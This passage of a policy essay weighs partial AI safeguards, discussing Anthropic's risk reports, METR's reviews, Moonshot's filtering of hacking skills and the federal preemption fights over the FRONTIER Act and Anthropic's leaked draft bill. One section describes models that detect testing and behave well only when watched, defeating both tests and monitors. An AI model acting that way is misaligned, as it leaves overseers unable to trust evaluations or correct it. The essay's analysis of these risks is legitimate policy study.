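Wildeford also has doubts about voluntary commitments. In 2018 Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. He compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All would benefit if everyone were careful, but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners while the others don't. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good beginning and that governments must be ready to step in.

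Wasil was harsher. He thought responsible scaling policies let companies keep racing as long as they agreed to run some tests, and that reliable tests for the worst dangers did not exist. He argued that society would not let technology executives run nuclear facilities on their own terms, and should not let them manage the risks of AI that way either. He wanted a global cap on the computing power used to develop AI, or at least a licensing agency.

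Companies have built many more tests since 2023, but Wasil's point about them still applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for this danger had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold is much less useful if experts with inside access can't tell whether it has.

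### When a partial measure is worth nothing, or less

A safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. Newsom gave this as part of his reason for vetoing SB 1047. Suppose monitoring halves the chance that an AI system causes damage each time it works unsupervised. If its owner feels reassured and leaves it unsupervised three times as often, the expected damage rises by half.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the filters during those eleven months was less safe than they thought. But the company's promise to publish risk reports also helped to correct the mistake, because outsiders learned about the gap through those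 reports.

A partial measure can also fail because the danger is all-or-nothing, like Lloyd George's chasm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign it. He wrote in *Time* that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought it might take 30 years to make superhuman AI safe, by which he meant "not perfect safety" but safety in the sense of not killing literally everyone.

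Engineers in other fields learn from their failures. Wildeford gives the example of a Pennsylvania dam that collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people, after which the state passed its first dam safety law. Yudkowsky thinks that after a comparable failure with superhuman AI, nobody would be left to pass a law. He has kept to this position, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt. MIRI followed it in November 2025 with a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047.

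Partial safeguards can be worthwhile even though extinction is all-or-nothing. A measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 18 percent is worth a great deal. Partial measures would be useless only if the chance stayed about the same until the safeguards were nearly complete. Yudkowsky believes something close to this, because he expects today's methods to fail together against an AI much more capable than the designers of those methods.

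"The General Theory of Second Best", a 1956 paper by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows another way a partial fix can go wrong. When one fault has to stay, fixing another doesn't necessarily improve the whole, even if an ideal world would have neither. For example, a factory might have a monopoly and also pollute a river. The monopoly lets it charge more and sell less, which limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but ignores the pollution, people get cheaper goods and dirtier water, and they may be worse off overall.

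An AI law could have this effect if it required tests before a public release but ignored models that companies use internally. A company might then keep its most capable model in-house for longer, where outsiders can't examine it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing at OpenAI. Kaplan's defense of Anthropic's new policy is similar, in that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most powerful models. That could be true, but any company could use the same excuse. To justify it, a company would have to show that its rivals are less careful and would take the lead.

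### How much several weak safeguards add up to

People who defend incomplete safeguards usually reply that nobody relies on just one. Suppose a company uses safety training, a filter on requests, and monitoring of what the model does, and each layer stops 80 percent of failures. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they all fail on the same cases, 20 percent gets through, and two of the layers add nothing.

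Even a small overlap in what the layers miss lets many more cases through. If 5 percent of cases defeat every layer for a shared reason, and the layers otherwise fail independently, about 5.4 percent get through, nearly seven times as many as with full independence.

Testing and monitoring could both fail for the same reason if an AI model can tell when people are watching. Such a model might behave well in every test and avoid doing anything suspicious under monitoring. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment that its models may notice tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

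### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases its models' weights for anyone to download. Once people have copies, it can't recall them or monitor how they're used, so it has fewer safeguards available than a company that keeps its weights private. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, it tried to make the model worse at hacking.

In the launch post on its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability grew with this training. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. Then it asked the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts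 at each. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent.

The older K3 had scored 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The extra training added about 57 points, and the filtering removed only a sixth of that gain. K3 was already a concern because British and American government testers had found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access and instructions, according to TechInformed.

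The cut looks even smaller given that an attacker often needs only one flaw to work. If an attacker had two such flaws to try, with independent chances of success, they would break in about 99 percent of the time using the unfiltered model and about 96 percent using the released model.

Moonshot argues that the filtering keeps its open model from extending what attackers can do. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the filtering but scores lower with it, so it gives attackers little that they couldn't already get. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that security experts rarely review. This is a reasonable case for the filtered release over an unfiltered one, but Moonshot could also have kept the weights private. A company that controls its own release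 has less of an excuse for a partial measure than a legislator who says a stronger bill wouldn't pass.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's layers of protection include training meant to give its models good aims, monitoring of their work, and restrictions on what they can access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether these models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or the training.

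The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it can't settle how good the safeguards are.

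Limited capability protects people as a safeguard does, but nobody built it, and it weakens as models improve. In the calculation above, losing one of three independent layers raises the share of failures that gets through from 0.8 to 4 percent. The increase could be larger here, because a more capable model may also be better at evading the remaining layers. In 2025 METR likewise relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, was low. Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment has since risen from "very low" to "low".

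## Does accepting a weak measure block a stronger one? Federal law and public support

In the United States, a weak federal law can override stronger state laws, which is called preemption. A weak law can also reduce support for a stronger one, because voters and legislators think somebody has dealt with the problem. Either effect lowers the chance of getting the stronger measure after accepting the weaker one, which is *a* in the acceptance rule.

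### The same law as a floor and as a ceiling

A law is a floor if later rules may exceed it and a ceiling if they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. If Congress enacted the same figure as a ceiling, those states' higher minimums would be void.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) applied this distinction to SB 53 in a November 2025 memo. ARI called the California law a good first step on transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". If a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require the company to reduce that risk. The state also has no routine way to check whether companies follow their own plans, so it relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

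California can tolerate these gaps for a while because it can fill them later. Its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. For example, the Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules, which California can close with an ordinary bill. If SB 53 had been a federal law that barred stricter state rules, only Congress could have closed it.

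A federal copy of SB 53 would also add little, because California already makes the large developers publish their safety plans, and anyone in the country can read them. If the federal law barred states from going further, it would override stricter state rules, such as the outside audits that Illinois will soon require. So someone can consistently support SB 53 as a state law and oppose a federal law with the same text.

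### The FRONTIER Act and the case for one national rule

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft went well beyond SB 53. It would require large developers to undergo audits, and a federal agency would license the outside organizations that judged whether the developers' safety plans were adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

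Rep. Lori Trahan's office promised in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that the draft turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

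Supporters of a single federal rule usually begin with cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework has to override state rules because a patchwork of them is expensive and confusing. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. A company that complies with one has done most of what the others require.

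Bullock makes a better case for federal law, based on what governments are able to do. Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, which is vague for such a new field, and its law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Because developers pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licenses. Bullock also thinks the federal government may soon have to intervene seriously in AI, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

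Bullock still judged the June draft harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad. He expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from regulating. On similar reasoning, a state law protecting children from chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by training their models differently. He worried most about laws not yet written. He thought that as the risks became harder to deny, states would probably pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that had been politically unrealistic in 2026, and that the draft would void them.

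The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the frontier safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. It would still override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But according to the summary on BillTrack50, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power none of those state laws is known to grant. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

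One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, made an argument close to the saying in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). He described the bill as "not perfect" but an important step, and said the country needed something that could pass this Congress. He added that it was only the first step, but the bill would stop states from taking some further steps themselves.

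The bill has moved slowly. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the change could bring a federal standard.

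### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model. Developers could pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

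Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license them. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would override the same state frontier laws as FRONTIER, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, leaving Congress as the only route to stronger rules. Hashim thought the draft improved on FRONTIER in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, but he also thought it could close off stronger regulation just as it was becoming politically possible.

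Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to the instructions for the court. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. If he is right, that part of the draft would do harm even if it had no effect on later laws.

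Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where Congress had already overridden state law. The draft preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, as well as state common law on liability.

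Cimino said that the power to block a model was substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He wanted the court to move quickly in an emergency, as courts can with workplace hazards. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the preemption language to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

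Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the company to suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. After that, a company could reasonably want a judge involved, whatever it thinks about safety.

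Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but rejects the comparison with workplace hazards. He argues that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also rejects the defense that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Lawmakers will treat a draft from a leading developer as a starting point and infer from it what the company would settle for, so a company that opens with a compromise may end up with less.

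In December, Amodei said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he admitted the preemption language was too broad and that his staff had gone beyond their intended task by writing a complete document. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

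Amodei also argued that court review could make regulation stricter. As 凤凰网 paraphrases him, an agency with unlimited power to block models may be lax in practice because it never has to justify its decisions, while an agency that must go to court tends to hold itself to a higher standard. This could be true of an agency that must defend its approvals as well as its refusals. But under the leaked draft, the department would go to court only to block something, so it could avoid the extra work by doing nothing.

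A requirement to persuade a judge would be much less worrying if states or a federal agency could later strengthen the law. The draft ruled out most such changes, and Cimino's promised revisions would restore only some of the states' role.

### Whether weak measures reduce public support

Voluntary commitments don't legally preempt anything, so they can block a law only by changing what people want. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), using experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Learning that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. This effect, which political scientists call crowding out, was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. AI companies came fairly close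 to that condition, since most of the leading Western developers signed the White House commitments.

A weak government policy can have the same effect. In "Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax" (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants who were told about a "nudge" that would enroll households in green energy plans unless they opted out were less likely to support a carbon tax than those who considered the tax alone. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When participants were told how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people supported the nudge as much as before.

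People's own efforts can also make them feel that enough is being done. Seth Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked a random group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. That group was less willing to support a higher carbon tax. But Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that focusing people on their personal behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

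These experiments measure people's opinions shortly after they read about a policy, and those opinions may not predict how a legislature votes two years later. The participants also knew a good deal about climate change and energy bills beforehand, while many people know much less about AI audits. A weak AI measure might reassure them more easily, or it might be how they first hear of the problem.

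The Hagmann experiments suggest that a sponsor may avoid much of the crowding out simply by telling the public how little a bill will achieve. Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" is a good example of such candor. Companies have less reason to be this candid about their own promises, especially if they hope to avoid regulation.

### When a first step leads to a second

Climate policy researchers have also studied "policy sequencing", in which weak measures can make stronger ones easier to adopt later. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in "Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy" (2015) that support for renewable energy created industries that lobbied for limits on carbon. Michael Pahle and colleagues (2018) traced similar sequences in Germany and California, where early policies helped remove obstacles to stricter ones, for instance by making clean technology cheaper.

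It's not obvious which group in AI would correspond to the solar companies. SB 53 mostly makes developers publish documents, and few people earn a living from that. An audit requirement does create an industry with an interest in more audits, although auditors whom developers choose and pay may prefer easy audits.

Illinois's SB 315 is the best example of a weaker AI law leading to a stronger one. It became law in mid-2026, less than a year after California's SB 53, with nearly the same transparency rules plus the outside audits that California had dropped. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said that Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in five other states after SB 53 passed, and he believed it had played a key role in Illinois. California will also soon begin designating and overseeing organizations that verify AI risks, so SB 53 evidently didn't stop the state from doing more.

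This sequence doesn't show whether SB 53 helped. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills requiring audits by November 2025, when ARI wrote its memo, and the idea goes back at least to SB 1047. Illinois might have passed a law anyway because of the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026. If California had required audits in 2025, Illinois might have copied that requirement and added something else.

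New York's experience suggests the opposite. ARI's memo presented the legislature's version of RAISE as better than SB 53. A month later, Governor Hochul insisted on cutting the bill back to something close to SB 53. The California law didn't preempt anything, but it gave her a respectable alternative to the stronger bill. She might have insisted on similar cuts without SB 53, but it must have made them easier to write and defend.

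White House opposition blocked a frontier AI bill in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, by Republican Doug Fiefia, died in the state Senate after a letter from the Trump administration. Fiefia then ousted a sitting senator. The bill's failure had no evident connection with any weaker law, which suggests that strong bills can fail for reasons other than crowding out.

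### Keeping a measure open to strengthening

The sponsors of a federal law could give its preemption an expiry date. The June draft would override state laws for three years but keep the federal safety duties in force after that, so states could then add stricter rules. Trahan's office said the deadline would force Congress to remain engaged. But three years is a long time in AI; GPT-4 was only a few months old three years before the draft appeared. Congress could also extend the preemption when it ran out. Putting an expiry date on the safety rules would be riskier, because useful laws can lapse for unrelated reasons. Roll Call notes that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay the long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

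Congress could also let an agency update the rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because evaluators can change their methods as models change. ARI wants an agency to be able to change which companies and incidents a federal law covers. But an agency could use this power badly or not at all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who would have overseen the June draft's rules, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thought the powers might still be worth creating in case later events made the government more willing to use them. Bullock also warned that courts have become reluctant to let agencies read broad powers into vague laws, so Congress would have to spell the powers out.

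The most direct protection is to override as little state law as possible. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules and leaves other state laws alone. This would preserve most of the benefit that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes to the current arrangement, in which states try different approaches. But such a bill might lose too many votes to pass. Cimino said some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't constrain regulation. Narrow preemption is also hard to write. Anthropic said it wanted preemption to be "scalpel-like", but its own draft contained language that its chief executive later called too broad.
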